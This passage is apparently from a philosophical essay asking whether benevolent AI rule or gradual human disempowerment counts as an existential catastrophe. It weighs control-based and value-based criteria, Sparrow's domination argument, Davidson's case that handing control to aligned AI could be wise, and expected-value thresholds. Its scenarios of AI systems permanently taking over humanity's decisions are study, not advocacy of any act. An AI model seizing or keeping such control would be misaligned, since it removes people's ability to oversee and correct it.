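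Another possible repair is to require that the people in control reason well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a great future to building an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. Likewise, people who try hard to work out what is best might find a great future they would almost never reach by accident.

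If good reasoning led everyone to the same values, the number of people in charge would matter much less. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* reports that a surprising number of people think a single ruler of the world would have quite a good chance of bringing about a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think values are unlikely to converge so widely. A dictator who reflected carefully could still pass a test of good reasoning while failing a test of shared control, so the two repairs can conflict.

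Reasoning well could mean following a good procedure, with plenty of time, accurate information, open debate and no manipulation. People could follow such a procedure and still choose a future that wastes most of the value that was possible. The critical essay on *Better Futures* points out that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, without arguing for it, that reflection is how people would arrive at correct moral views. Alternatively, reasoning could count as good only if it tends to reach the right answers. The control criterion would then depend on a standard of value, which it was supposed to avoid.

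MacAskill's own goal, which he calls "viatopia", combines both repairs. It is a state in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be". He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. People could work towards such a state without agreeing on what the best future is, which preserves the main attraction of the control criterion. But the definition refers to near-best outcomes, so this kind of control is still worth having because of the value it could lead to.

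Good reasoning also doesn't obviously require humans to be in charge. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. Anyone who revises the control criterion to require good reasoning therefore needs a separate argument for why humans must do that reasoning.

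## Would a good future steered by AI count as a catastrophe?

If AI systems found the right moral view and ran society by it, the future could be very good even though humans had no control over it. Such benevolent AI rule would be a catastrophe by the control criterion if humans could never take the power back, but apparently not by the value criterion. However likely this future is, it shows clearly how the two criteria differ. The people in it would live well, and the question is whether their loss of control would still be serious enough to count as existential.

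### What humans could lose

"Disempowerment" can refer to several losses that don't have to come together. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- Domination: someone has illegitimate power over people, where power over people means being able to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build a good life from day to day, with food and shelter, friendships, and something meaningful to do.
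- Disenfranchisement: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Power over people requires someone to be under it, whereas several parties can gain the power to do things at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, for example, and the patients gain abilities too. Bales points out that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is about the power to do things, because money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument doesn't by itself show that humans lose power whenever AI systems gain it. Humans might lose power if the systems took resources that people need or used their abilities to control people, but it would take a further argument to show that this would happen.

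The three losses can also occur separately. The billionaire with obedient AI dominates everyone he leaves alive, but humanity isn't disenfranchised in this sense, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. Bales also describes the reverse, a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans have no say in nearly everything that happens, but nobody is incapacitated. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about human flourishing and autonomy, or because humans have weapons that deter an attack. In the second case people may not even be dominated, since they can defend themselves.

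By definition, benevolent AI rule involves disenfranchisement, because AI systems make the decisions, but not incapacitation, because the results wouldn't be good if people had no friends and nothing worthwhile to do.

Whether a good future steered by AI involves domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales mostly stays neutral about this, but suggests that it matters whether the powerful could act against the interests of the people under them, or without responding to those interests. AI systems that no human could restrain would probably be able to do both, however well they behaved. He mentions a possible exception, in which AI systems set up institutions that limit what any of them can do to humans.

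He also leaves open whether the galaxy case should count as disempowerment. He finds it hard to separate the choice of word from the value judgement, because the worse the situation is for humans, the more reasonable it is to call them disempowered. This is awkward for the control criterion, which appealed partly because people could apply it without first agreeing on what is good.

### The case against a kind master

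In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we're lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would be a terrible outcome even if the owners were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument: we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us; a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist.

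Sparrow takes his idea of domination from Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not being at anyone's mercy. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person subject to it has no control over it, even if it is neither random nor malicious. In Pettit's example, a rider lets a horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse isn't free because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

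Friendliness therefore isn't enough. A superintelligence that interfered only when this was in our interests would be acting on its own view of them, and Sparrow writes that a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if it asked what they wanted before acting, as a good government does. On this view, citizens are free under such a government only because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also doubts that an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to harm us would be a genuine agent, and therefore that it would be truly intelligent, because its desires would be fixed.

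He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without having to flatter anyone, even if some are rich and others poor. Humans could never be on those terms with something that could do whatever it liked to them.

Luck explains why this matters by comparing it to flying. People accept a small chance of a crash because the plane will normally arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if even friendly AI rule is bad, there is little point in working out how likely it is, unless the alternatives are worse.

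Sparrow's argument has some support in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which counted the permanent enslavement of a people as a terminal outcome. If benevolent AI rule is enslavement, it is terminal for all of humanity, so it seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. But Bostrom considered enslavement terminal because the victims lose the chance of a life they aspire to. People who aspire above all to govern themselves would lose that chance, while Wozniak, if he was serious, would get the life he wants. Most people probably want both freedom and many things that a good ruler could give them.

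### Could refusing to hand over be the mistake?

Davidson takes nearly the opposite view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. He considers humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects and could get civilisation through many difficult problems. Refusing to hand over control might therefore be "a grave mistake". Kulveit and colleagues worry that human decision-making might come to look like an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that view would be reasonable, and asks readers to imagine letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

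What matters to him is whether the decisions are good for humans, or are what humans would have wanted. He suggested that handing over decisions could increase people's "effective control of the situation". Similarly, a patient is more likely to get the result they want by letting a surgeon operate than by operating on themselves. "Control" can mean making the decisions or getting the results you would have chosen. The control criterion uses the first meaning, and someone who cares only about the second has no reason to accept it.

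Davidson's claim applies only to AI that people have strong evidence is deeply aligned, and he agrees that being well aligned takes more than not trying to kill everyone. So he isn't recommending that people hand over control to an AI just because it seems friendly.

One could go further and deny that rule on such terms disempowers people at all. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, help them bond and advance their careers. It would be a mistake to say that the coach disempowers the team.

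The example works well for a handover that people have agreed to and can end, but less well for permanent rule. Basketball players can quit, and each new player chooses to join. If one generation handed over control for good, everyone born later would be under a coach they had never accepted and could not leave. If people lost control without choosing to, even the first generation would not have consented.

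Allen discusses one view on which power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit, and another on which it isn't domination as long as the person benefits, whatever the holder's aim. Bales prefers the first, stricter view. He would still call it domination if an AI made people better off merely as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, though the benefits might outweigh the harm. A truly benevolent AI would not dominate people on either view, but it would on Pettit's account, because people still couldn't control what it did. Whether benevolent AI rule is domination therefore depends on whether power becomes legitimate through the good it does or only through the control people have over it.

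Luck accepts Pettit's account, on which a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this has to be bad. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Sparrow's reasoning therefore implies that we should hope no God exists, even one who never intervenes. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The same reasoning applies to a distant alien civilisation that could interfere with us but is wise and kind enough to do so only when it is right. It would seem strange to hope that no such aliens exist.

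Luck then compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humans transform themselves, and they slowly become corrupt. To protect their life of luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might rival them. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although humans are less free in it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

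To make this seem less drastic, Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible. In her view, children need care and intimacy, which require parents to have some unchecked power over them.

These comparisons support less than they might seem to. In the alien story, the AI only has to block one atrocity, which is a much more limited power than deciding society's whole direction. Children grow up, and good parents prepare them to make their own decisions, so the comparison with parents (like Davidson's ten-year-old) suits temporary rule better than permanent rule. Luck also says that adults may differ from children in ways that matter here. God is good by definition in this argument, but an AI's goodness would depend on how people had built and trained it. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence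 would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

Still, the distant aliens are a difficulty for anyone who thinks domination alone makes a future catastrophic. If we discovered that such aliens existed, Pettit's account would imply that we had never been entirely free, but it would be odd to conclude that an existential catastrophe had been under way throughout human history. Pettit also holds that freedom from domination comes in degrees. So even if Sparrow is right that people under benevolent AI rule would lose something important, we still need to know how much of the future's value they would lose.

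### Self-government as part of the value

One compromise is to treat self-government as something worth having. Its loss would then count under the value criterion, along with any loss of happiness, friendship or knowledge.

Suppose that self-government makes up 30% of the value humanity could attain, and that AI rule removes all of it but achieves the other 70%. That loss would be far larger than any other in history. But the outcome isn't a whimper in the 2002 sense, because 70% is far more than "a minuscule degree". If "minuscule" means 1%, self-government would have to make up at least 99% of attainable value for its loss to count as a whimper, leaving at most 1% for love, art, understanding and the absence of suffering combined. Few people believe that, even among those who would fight for self-government.

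Greaves's suggested thresholds for a "large fraction" are easier to reach. If people could otherwise have been sure of the best future, losing self-government would be an existential catastrophe when self-government makes up more than 50% of attainable value, or more than 90% on the stricter threshold. A 30% share would meet neither threshold.

But people couldn't have been sure of the best future, and this makes the comparison more favourable to AI rule. Let s be the share of attainable value that consists in self-government, and let q be the fraction of everything else that humans would achieve if they stayed in charge. A self-governing humanity achieves s + (1 − s)q, whereas perfect AI rule achieves 1 − s. AI rule is therefore better whenever

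q < (1 − 2s) / (1 − s)

With s at 30%, this is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. Someone who gives self-government that much weight should still prefer perfect AI rule if they expect humans to achieve less than about 57% of everything else. Once s passes 50%, no value of q satisfies the inequality, so a humanity that governed itself and achieved nothing else at all would still be better than perfect AI rule. That is roughly how much weight someone has to give self-government to reject AI rule however good it is. (The calculation assumes that humans stay alive and keep all of their self-government, so it leaves out the risk that they destroy themselves or end up under a human tyrant.)

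Self-government may also affect how much other goods are worth. A friendship or an achievement might be worth less if it exists only because a master allows it. Luck notes that Pettit regards freedom as a necessary condition for justice and democracy, so losing freedom could mean losing other goods too. In that case the values would multiply rather than add, like the flaws that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. If having a master reduces the value of everything else by 30%, 70% remains, as before. If it reduces that value to almost nothing, benevolent AI rule would count as a whimper.

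The extreme version is hard to believe. Most people in history have lived under rulers they had no realistic way to remove, and it seems wrong to say that their friendships and work were worth almost nothing. A defender might answer that those people could hope their grandchildren would be free, while nobody under permanent AI rule could. That difference is real, but even if losing hope makes each life worse, it would have to remove nearly all the value of each life for the future to be a whimper.

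The loss also depends on what people want to govern. Hardly anyone today noticeably influences where civilisation as a whole is going. When people say they value self-government, they may mostly mean running their own lives and having a say in their town or country. AI systems could leave much of this to humans, as they do with Earth in the galaxy case, and still decide civilisation's overall course. Someone who puts self-government at 30% for these reasons should think benevolent AI rule loses less than 30%.

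### Potential, before and after the fact

The compromise treats an existential catastrophe as a large loss of value, whereas Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, reproduces his explanation that this potential depends on what people could accomplish by acting together. Taken alone, this explanation might suggest that humanity's potential is gone once AI systems do all the steering, however good the results are.

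But Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, meaning that they can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If humanity fails, this "upwards force" disappears, so he counts any new moral agents we create as part of humanity. AI rulers would be moral agents if they acted well because they recognised good reasons for doing so, and humanity's potential would then continue through them. They would not be moral agents if they produced good results without understanding why they were good, somewhat as a thermostat keeps a room comfortable. Whether AI rulers' own lives matter morally is a separate question.

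Ord's test is harder to apply to rulers of this second kind. Convergence Analysis reads his definition as referring to the potential of humanity or its descendants to cause morally valuable outcomes. It considered referring to the potential for value in the universe instead, but rejected this because aliens, or another intelligent species that evolved on Earth, might create value after humanity had failed. It kept to humanity's potential and accepted the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all.

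Under benevolent rule by AI systems that aren't moral agents, humans might lose the ability to bring about good outcomes, even though good outcomes would still happen. But humans built these systems, so one could also say that humanity is still causing the good outcomes through them.

Other remarks by Ord suggest more clearly that loss of value is what matters. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His example of a catastrophe in which civilisation survives is an unrecoverable dystopia, which has "little or no value". Benevolent AI rule may also lock humanity into a set of futures, but good ones. On balance, Ord's definition doesn't seem to make benevolent AI rule a catastrophe, at least if the rulers are moral agents.

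Greaves notes that an existential catastrophe could be defined after the fact, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody could then be certain, when AI systems took power, whether this was a catastrophe, because it would depend on how they went on to rule. Oddly, the definition would also make helping a stranger across the road an existential catastrophe if this slightly changed who met whom, and therefore which people were born, and one of those people set up a permanent dictatorship a century later.

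The alternative is to judge an event by its expected value beforehand. Suppose people give total power to an AI they know almost nothing about, and it happens to rule well. Judged afterwards, this wasn't a catastrophe, but judged by expected value, it may well have been one. Greaves describes a dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing, and suggests that if they succeed, we could call what happened an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe". Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this term for the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an event that raises expected value by at least about as much as the future was already worth.

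The same dictatorship illustrates one reason why Greaves understands potential as expected value. If potential were the best future still possible, the dictatorship would wrongly count as destroying none of it, because the 1% chance of escape leaves the best possible future as good as before.

Benevolent AI rule could be a eucatastrophe, and Greaves mentions "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future example. Suppose that before handing control to AI, people could expect to achieve only 35% of attainable value, because they might go extinct or waste most of what they had. A handover that guaranteed 70% would double the expected value of the future, even though it ended all human self-government.

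Davidson's "grave mistake" can also count as a catastrophe if we measure loss by expected value. Suppose that benevolent AI rule would achieve 70% of attainable value, while human rule would achieve only 10% in expectation, mostly because humans would probably destroy themselves. If a handover is as likely as not, the expected value of the future is 40%. A law that permanently banned the handover would reduce this to 10%, a loss of three-quarters. On Greaves's 50% threshold, the ban would be an existential catastrophe, and humans would have caused it by keeping control. The figures are invented, and someone more optimistic about humans would get a different result. But under the control criterion, the ban would not be a catastrophe whatever the figures, because it keeps humans in control.

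### Five cases

Benevolent AI rule could come about in several ways, and the test results are not the same for all of them. The table below assumes that self-government makes up 30% of attainable value and that AI rule achieves the rest, except in the fourth case, which leaves open what happens outside human society. The 2002 test is Bostrom's definition of a whimper, without the requirement that civilisation be posthuman.

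| Case | 2002 test | Ord's test | Expected-value test | Control criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to AI systems and can take them back. | No | No | No, if the evidence for good rule is strong | No |
| People knowingly hand over power for good. | No | No, if the rulers are moral agents; otherwise unclear | No, if the evidence for good rule is strong | Yes |
| Humans lose control for good without choosing to, and the AI systems turn out to rule well. | No | No, if the rulers are moral agents; otherwise unclear | Depends on what people could expect when they lost control | Yes |
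| Humans live comfortably but have a negligible say in what happens. | Depends on what the AI systems do with everything else | Depends on the same thing, and on whether they are moral agents | Depends on what one should expect them to do | Yes, if permanent |
| AI rule is good, but humans can't check whether it is. | No | No, if the rulers are moral agents; otherwise unclear | Yes or no, depending on whose evidence counts | Yes, if permanent |

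The first case is the only one that clearly passes the control criterion, and the closest to Allen's coach. But the power to take decisions back has to be real. One of Clarke's mechanisms for lock-in was that people might lose the skills needed to run society themselves. A parliament might then have the legal right to switch off the AI systems but be unable to use it, because the hospitals and power stations would stop working. Sparrow would also say the power is not real if the AI could refuse. Many handovers that looked revocable on paper would therefore belong in the second or third row.

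The control criterion is about whether humans can steer, and a few generations after a permanent handover of power to AI, no living human could. One could argue that people who knowingly hand over power never lose control, because the AI systems are carrying out their decision. Bales mentions a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems carry out a human plan after humanity is extinct, and says that in a sense humanity would still be directing civilisation. If that counts as control, so might a permanent handover with detailed instructions. But only the people who wrote the instructions would have that control. Their descendants would not, even if they discovered a serious mistake in the instructions.

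In the third case, nobody chose the outcome, and people who think consent matters could count its absence as a further loss of value. But raising the loss from 30% to 40% would not change the result of the 2002 test, and the expected-value test would still depend mostly on the odds of good rule. Suppose the future's expected value was 40% before people lost control, and losing control left a one-in-five chance of good rule, worth 70%, and otherwise nothing. Expected value would fall to 14%, a loss of 65%, which is a catastrophe on Greaves's lower threshold. If the AI systems then turned out to rule well, that would be a eucatastrophe. This description seems sensible, because people were right to try to prevent the loss of control and were very lucky in how it turned out.

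The comfortable humans of the fourth case could be living in Bales's galaxy case, or in a society where AI systems control nearly everything around them. Bales suggests asking whether the civilisation the AI systems build is morally desirable. He also asks whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires people to devote vast resources to doing good wherever possible. If it is, a galaxy full of worthless activity is an enormous loss, however happy people on Earth are. If it isn't, a flourishing human society on one planet may achieve most of what matters, and humans lose little by having almost no say in everything else.

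Bales adds that the answer may depend on when one asks. Once AI systems that matter morally exist in huge numbers, it might be fair for them to have most of the say. But that doesn't mean people should want this outcome while they are still deciding whether to create such systems.

The fifth case is the hardest to judge, and may also be the most realistic, because people might never fully understand systems much more capable than themselves. Different versions of the expected-value test give different results here. Greaves prefers to use the probabilities supported by the available evidence, which depend on who is judging. AI systems that knew their own goals could be confident that little had been lost. Humans with no way of checking might reasonably think that most of the expected value was gone, and for them the takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves also considers using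 objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. If the AI systems' goals already guarantee good rule, the objective chance of a good future is high, so there is no catastrophe even if every human is sure there has been one.

Someone deciding whether to hand over power can use only the first version, because they have only their own evidence to go on. Davidson's argument doesn't apply to such a handover, because it assumes strong evidence of deep alignment. Being able to take the power back would help if people could eventually tell whether the AI systems were ruling well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI rule is good and worth 70%, and a 20% chance that it is worthless. A permanent handover is then worth 56%. If people could recognise bad rule in time and return to a future worth 40%, the handover would be worth 64%.

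But if they can never tell good rule from bad, the power to end it gains them little. They would be as likely to end good rule as bad, and since good rule is four times as likely here, they would do better never to use the power.

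## Whose values decide whether value has been lost?

People need a standard to tell good AI rule from bad. Bostrom's definition of a whimper refers only to "the things we value", a phrase that can be read in at least three ways.

- On the present-values reading, it means what people value now.
- On the reflective reading, it means what they would value if they knew all the relevant facts, heard the best arguments and had as long as they needed to think.
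- On the objective reading, it means what is valuable whoever values it, even if nobody ever does.

Moral realists believe in the kind of facts about value that the objective reading requires. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they have to use one of the other two readings.

### One civilisation, three verdicts

Imagine a civilisation ten thousand years from now, spread across many stars. Its people are conscious, healthy, rich and at peace, and they spend most of their time on a kind of collective music that nobody today could follow. They have no families, romance, jokes, privacy or religion, and they take no interest in nature or history. People lost interest in these things over many centuries, without anyone forcing them to, and by now nobody could bring them back.

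On the present-values reading, most of what people value is gone. Peace and health remain, so someone who gives those a fifth of the total weight would say the future has lost four-fifths of its value. Someone who thinks a life without love is worth almost nothing would call this future a whimper.

On the reflective reading, the verdict depends on what people would value after learning what the music is like, which nobody can say yet. They might decide that they had prized love and jokes mainly for closeness and delight, which these musicians have in another form. Or they might decide that nothing can replace a parent's love for a child. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described both kinds of change in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. He said that with more thought he might come to like a future in which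 self-replicating probes congratulate one another as they take over the universe. He also said that at first he hadn't much minded the idea of some other race running the Earth in a thousand years, until he thought of his children and their descendants and wondered on which day someone would kill, starve or replace them.

On the objective reading, people's opinions are at best evidence about what is valuable. The musicians may have the best civilisation there has ever been if conscious enjoyment is all that matters, but if love is good in itself, then even though they will never miss it, they lack something important.

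Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that no facts can settle what "potential" means, since an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres gives two awkward cases. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species, so *Homo sapiens* is extinct but nothing seems to have gone wrong. In the other, the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist, and its copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Torres tentatively suggests defining an existential risk by what happens to the current population or "any future population that we care about". A footnote adds populations we would care about if we knew about them, which moves the definition from the values we hold now towards those we would hold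 on reflection.

| Future | What people value now | What they would value after reflection | What is valuable whoever values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The civilisation of musicians | Mostly lost | Depends on whether people would come to endorse it | Depends on whether its music and contentment are worth having |
| A wiser species descended from humans | Partly lost, if it outgrows today's concerns | Probably kept | Kept, if it is wise about what matters |
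| Today's values, enforced for ever | Kept | Lost to the extent that reflection would have changed them | Lost to the extent that today's values are mistaken |

### A Roman judges the present

Suppose a Roman citizen of about AD 100 could see the world today. He values Rome's rule over other peoples, public sacrifice to its gods, military glory, and a father's authority over a household that includes slaves. By those values, the last nineteen centuries have gone terribly. The empire has fallen, its temples are ruins, and slavery is illegal. He might be glad that people still study Roman law and read Virgil, but he would probably think these a poor remnant of what he valued. The decline was gradual and nobody can reverse it. If "we" means the Roman and his friends, this is a whimper on the present-values reading, leaving aside the requirement that the civilisation be posthuman.

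Few people today would agree that a catastrophe has taken place, and the Roman might have changed his mind after enough reflection. The philosopher Seneca, a generation or two earlier, had written that slaves were fellow human beings whom masters should treat kindly, though he didn't call for abolition. A Roman who took that thought further might have welcomed the end of slavery. But Aristotle, who thought about ethics as hard as anyone in the ancient world, defended slavery, so reflection might not have changed every Roman's mind. On the objective reading, if slavery was wrong in AD 100, abolition was a gain whether or not reflection would have led the Roman to recognise it.

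The present-values reading therefore makes "catastrophe" relative to the generation judging it. Every generation suffers some loss of this kind if its descendants abandon things it cared about. This use of the word is coherent, but it gives people today no reason to regret the loss of Rome's values, and it would give the musicians no reason to regret the loss of ours.

### Progress or drift?

One argument against fixing our values for ever is that if people a thousand years ago had fixed theirs, they would have prevented changes that nearly everyone now thinks were improvements. Duvenaud calls this argument a "moral optical illusion".

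He argues that people judge the past by how far it differs from their own standards. Suppose that moral standards wander at random. Those of a thousand years ago will probably differ from today's more than those of five hundred years ago, so history will look like moral progress even if nobody has ever learned anything about morality. Future standards will also drift away from today's, which will look like decline when judged by today's values. People in any other century would see the peak in their own time.

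This is a good objection to extrapolating from the past, but it doesn't show that there has been no progress. Old astronomy also looks worse the further back one goes, and astronomy did improve. Similarly, Wiblin said in the interview that people who had locked in the natural science of AD 1000 would have gone on making the same errors for ever. Astronomy differs from values, though, because astronomers can check their predictions. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but doesn't correct an agent's goals in the same way.

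Progress and drift might still differ in what causes them. If people made a change because they had heard better arguments, that is some reason to call it progress, whereas its supporters having bigger armies is not. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that moral change isn't a random walk, because good argument influences culture, though he thinks only weakly. He would like society to go through a "long reflection", in which people debate which values to keep before doing anything drastic that might fix them permanently. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, worried that if past progress was luck, a thousand more years of change might undo it.

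Some of the changes people are proudest of may have had little to do with argument. Kulveit and colleagues argued that states built schools partly because they needed workers and soldiers. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's example of Prussia, which began educating its citizens in the 1700s, against the wishes of its elites, because armies with muskets needed educated men. Mass education could still have been an improvement, but nobody should count on the same process to produce more improvements.

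Duvenaud concludes that people "by definition, want value lock-in", because it's unclear in what sense someone holds a value if they don't mind losing it. That seems hasty, since people can hold a value firmly and still want to hear arguments against it, as they might with a scientific belief. But he allows for this by saying that anyone who wants moral progress should treat it as one of the values to lock in, and that we should preserve our values in some abstract form rather than in every detail. He would even let AI systems make the decisions eventually, if humans who were asked about the results would approve of them on reflection. This position is much closer to the reflective reading than to the present-values one.

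### Must the future inherit human values?

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human "morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.) Yudkowsky imagines the objection that a galaxy of beings quite unlike us, pursuing their own goals, would be fine. He agrees, and thinks a good future would look like that, so he isn't defending present values, though his claim is easily read that way. He worries that without the inheritance, the future would be dull and pointless instead of strange and wonderful.

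He argues that value has many parts and that losing just one of them can ruin the whole. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and friendship, but didn't care whether they were real, would have those feelings without discovering anything or having a friend. We also can't count on other minds to share our taste for novelty. An efficient agent needs to explore only until further search stops being useful, and most possible agents would then repeat the best thing they had found. He thinks liking novelty for its own sake is a quirk of how humans evolved. He also argues that improving on human morals requires a criterion of "better", which only human brains contain.

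So the musicians' history has some importance. If their ancestors gave up romance and jokes after thinking it over by recognisably human standards, Yudkowsky could accept the result as a good future that we don't understand. If competition wore them away, he would expect the music to be worthless too.

He also writes that we can't "let go of the steering wheel". His argument requires human values, rather than living humans, to guide the future, although the phrase sounds like the control criterion. An AI that had really inherited those values could provide that guidance, so the only objection to benevolent AI rule that follows from his argument is that such an AI might be very hard to build.

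How hard this is depends partly on how fragile value is. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's reply that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes an entire value, but an AI that learned values from people might make smaller errors.

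Carlsmith worries that the argument applies to other people as well as to AI. People who agree about ordinary choices can disagree wildly about what should happen when their values are pursued to the limit. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would support building a hospital, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends have no objection to repeating the best experience for ever, or to living in a convincing simulation, so Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that their ideal future would be nearly worthless.

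Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that each person should trust only their own current values, since even reading a book might change them. Carlsmith treats this conclusion as a reason to examine the assumptions behind it and does not endorse it. He thinks that plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that maximized paperclips, and that people should worry less about who would make a good dictator and more about keeping a balance of power.

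Still, this is a problem for the reflective reading, which assumes there is one answer to what "we" would value. Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that so far lacks a defence. If people's considered values stay far apart, the musicians' civilisation could be a triumph for some of us and a whimper for others, and neither side would be mistaken.

### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

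Hanson doubts that AI deserves special suspicion. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that human values have changed faster whenever human capacities grew faster. People now live through more change than their ancestors did, so the old have more reason to dislike the values of the more powerful young. Some people answer that AI would change values faster than other descendants would. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson replies that culture would change values fairly fast even without AI, and that he isn't sure why speed in clock time should matter.

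In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz retells a debate in which Grace suggested that core values such as happiness had stayed much the same despite the changes. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how much human values can vary. He suspected that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he prefers to let our artificial descendants adapt to their worlds and choose what to become.

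Hanson seems right that keeping humans in charge wouldn't keep today's values in charge, but it is less clear why that should be reassuring. Someone could accept everything he says about history and decide to worry about human descendants as well as AI. And if the reason for letting descendants choose is that it's good for beings to live by their own values, that is itself a value some people hold today. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he argues that hardly anyone who claims to be open to every kind of mind would welcome a universe of paperclips.

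The philosopher Bernard Williams took the human side more directly in his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. Critics of "speciesism" compare a preference for humans to racism. Williams rejected the comparison and denied that the preference depends on believing humans matter most to the universe. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything could matter more or less. Humans matter to humans, and our concern for other animals is also a human concern. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better if they managed humans or even got rid of them. If a human found their reasons convincing and wanted to help, Williams thought it would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

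This loyalty differs from Yudkowsky's. If humans died out and left behind strange beings who had inherited their values, Yudkowsky could call the future a success, but Williams's argument would still give humans a reason to resist being replaced. His argument doesn't settle which human values to use, because the Roman was human too. Moral realists would also reject the premise about the cosmic point of view, since they can say that torture is bad without supposing that the universe disapproves of it.

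### How closely do lost influence and lost value go together?

On the present-values reading, losing influence almost guarantees losing value, because successors will rarely share today's values by chance. If each generation kept 95% of what the previous one valued, and there were four generations to a century, about 13% would survive after a thousand years and less than 2% after two thousand. But the same decline could happen under human successors, so keeping humans in charge would only help if today's humans somehow bound later ones. By this standard, an AI built to enforce the values of 2026 might preserve more value than free human descendants would.

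The link is looser on the reflective reading, because people might come to endorse a future they hadn't chosen. Duvenaud thinks it would be very strange if we accidentally disempowered ourselves and ended up with something we would have wanted, and he agreed with Wiblin that there is no reason to leave it to chance. This is a good reason for people to keep their influence as a safeguard, at least until they have finished reflecting.

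On the objective reading, either loss can happen without the other. Wiblin suggested that machines might take over and do what is truly valuable even though no human approved. Humans could also stay in control for ever and never find out what is worth doing. Duvenaud answers that moral truth wouldn't help unless the successors cared about it, and he expects competition to favour those that care about growth. If he is right, influence and value would still tend to disappear together, but because of competition rather than the meaning of "value".

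Duvenaud's own forecast shows how much can depend on the standard. He puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, with doom meaning roughly the loss of almost everything he values. Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a busy future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if Duvenaud now sees no beauty in what they would be doing. He said 5% or 10%, mostly because a permanent world power might get its values wrong. These are rough guesses from someone who described himself as morally confused, but changing only what counts as good lowers his estimate by at least 60 percentage points.

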